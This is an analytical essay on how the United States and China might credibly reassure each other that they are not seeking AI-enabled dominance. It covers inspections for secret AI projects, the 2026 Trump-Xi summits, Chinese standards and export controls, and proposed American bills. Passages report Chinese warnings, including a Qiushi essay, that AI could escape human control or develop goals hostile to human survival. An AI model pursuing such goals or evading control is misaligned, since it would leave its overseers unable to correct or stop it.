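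Automatic degradation would instead weaken the system's owner if it attacked first. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike might cut the power to important American military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy might fake the trigger, and a false alarm could disable the data centers of a country that had done nothing wrong.

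All these guarantees have to outlast the systems they cover. Developers already use AI to help build its successors, so a guarantee about one model is of little use unless it also covers the next one. But a mechanism that imposed rules on every later generation could also lock in bad rules and stop people from correcting an AI that had gone wrong.

### Proving that a capability does not exist

A guarantee could reassure a rival only if the rival were sure that the AI systems it knows about either can't help with domination or have no tendency to, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about.

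The methods for checking known systems are still immature. Inspectors would need detailed access to a model, but its owner would worry that they might learn how to build one. They would also have to repeat their checks, because a few days of extra training can change what a model will do.

Ruling out secret systems is harder, because inspectors can miss them. Iraq had this problem before the 2003 invasion, when UN inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons but the American government still believed they existed. If an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret AI project, and inspectors would have a 50 percent chance of finding it, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the observer's estimate only to about 11 percent. If inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of finding it, the estimate falls to about 2 percent.

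Patell and Guest think inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country to get this kind of confidence. Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting that. A state that did would send a far stronger signal than any speech, because it would give up the secrecy that a bid for dominance would probably need.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments have mostly talked. Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). American interest in more talks then grew. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had alarmed American officials. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared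 losing the race. Both accounts attribute a friendly step to circumstances rather than goodwill, so neither would give Beijing much reason to trust the United States more.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue. The name can mislead readers because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese State Council's version, in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to AI.

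Xi said in Washington that AI must remain "always under human control," while Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's position sounds more cautious, but it also suited a country that was behind, because limits on frontier AI would bind the leader first, whatever the follower planned to do later.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, though Trump said they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep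 humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

The pledge reveals almost nothing about whether either state would try to dominate others, because a war of conquest ordered by a human general would comply with it. It may still make accidents less dangerous. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* mentions research in which national security experts were less inclined to escalate after a human error than after an error by an AI-directed system. The incident channel is also useful for making accidents less dangerous. Two hostile governments can both want to avoid a war that neither chose, which is why Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

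Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The restrictions cost American companies sales, so Beijing would reasonably give them more weight than the guardrails. But they show only that Washington wants to stay ahead, which it would want whether it was acting out of fear or a desire to dominate.

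### China's warnings, standards and export controls

In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. China had proposed it a year earlier. A government that wanted to avoid an AI disaster would support such a body, and so would one that wanted to write the rules for everyone else. China's membership would be a costly signal if the organization could inspect Chinese AI projects or punish China for breaking its rules.

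Chinese officials have also warned repeatedly that AI might escape human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a halt to superintelligence, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which leaves out unpromising signals. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that China's latest safety framework says AI may begin to accelerate its own development.

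In mid-November, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself. It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

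The *Qiushi* essay is cheap talk as a promise to foreigners, but it may be better evidence of what the party fears than most cheap talk is. *Qiushi* is written largely for party members, and a government that only wanted them to build AI faster would gain little by telling them that AI could threaten humanity. This makes Chinese cooperation on safety somewhat more likely. It is little help in judging whether China seeks dominance, because a state that meant to rule the world with AI would also need the AI to obey.

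China's plans for safety standards are also weak evidence of its future intentions. On November 3 the country's economic planning agency said that it would speed up AI legislation and set standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Strict standards would slow Chinese companies down, but a party that wants to control everything at home would impose them anyway, and it could exempt the military.

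China's draft export controls, published in October, would lose Chinese companies some business abroad, but they are weak evidence of whether its intentions are peaceful. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A state that planned to dominate others would want to keep its best technology at home, but so would one that was worried about misuse or responding in kind to the American chip controls.

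The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Sharing models freely is a poor way to build a decisive advantage, so continued sharing is mildly reassuring. It would be much more reassuring if China were ahead, because a country that is behind gains users and outside help by giving its models away.

### American proposals to slow down

Some American proposals would require much greater sacrifices than anything the two presidents have agreed to. Amodei's November plan would let the government block risky training and have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major bills from members of Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act,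 still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but no binding federal safety standards.

None of these is law, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation: "Frankly, I won't allow that." So Beijing has little reason to treat them as signals from the American government. They are better evidence of how divided the United States is, which matters because a later president might think differently.

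If Congress did pass a mandatory wait, it would reveal more about American intentions if the American lead were small. A country that is a year ahead could wait 90 days and still be nine months ahead, so even a government planning to dominate others might accept the delay. The same wait could erase a three-month lead, so few such governments would agree to it. Licensing is a less clear signal, because officials who can block a dangerous model may also find it easier to take one over for military use.

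| Act | Cost to the state | Would a state bent on dominance do it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Very small | Yes, to avoid accidents and opposition | Cheap talk, but useful in a crisis |
| Pledge to keep humans in major military decisions | None until someone can check it | Yes | Cheap talk |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Some money and effort | Yes, to shape the rules | Close to cheap talk |
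| *Qiushi* essay | Small | Probably, since it needs AI that obeys | Cheap talk, with some evidence of real fear |
| Chinese safety standards | Moderate, if enforced | Yes, perhaps with military exemptions | Costly, but weak evidence |
| Chinese draft export controls | Lost business abroad | Yes | Costly, but not reassuring |
| American chip controls | Lost sales | Yes | Costly, but not reassuring |
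| American bills and the proposed wait | Large, if they become law | Less likely when its lead is short | Cheap until enacted, then possibly costly |

Neither government has yet done anything that a state seeking dominance would clearly refuse to do. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June 2026, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement, and the summits since then have not produced one. This inaction is only weak evidence that either government seeks dominance, since governments that only wanted to be safe would also hesitate to go first.

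### Whether reassurance gives away leverage

Many Americans would object to reassuring Beijing at all. A large lead in AI might win concessions on Taiwan, trade or human rights even if the United States never used it to attack, and a promise of restraint would weaken that leverage. China might also accept the promise, give nothing in return and ask for more.

Patell and Guest answer that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. They argue that a preventive war with a major power would be terrible for Americans even if they won, so Washington should give up the ability to trample its rivals if keeping it makes such a war too likely. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. They agree that a rival might use the fear of war to extract unreasonable promises, and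 they would limit commitments to reasonable ones, such as respecting sovereignty.

This answer is strong if preventive war is a serious danger. If a war would mean a loss of 80 for the United States and reassurance cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 5, reassurance would be worth about 4, which might well be more than the leverage is worth. If the chance were only 1 percent to begin with, reassurance could be worth at most 0.8. Experts disagree widely about which starting chance is closer to the truth, and the people who most expect superintelligent AI to bring a decisive advantage have the most reason to worry about the higher one.

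The United States could not credibly promise to respect China's sovereignty while planning to use superintelligent AI to change how China is governed. Such a promise would also rule out Amodei's hope of using a democratic lead to limit repression inside authoritarian states. It is probably the promise the party would most like to hear. Washington could still impose sanctions over Xinjiang and refuse to sell surveillance technology.
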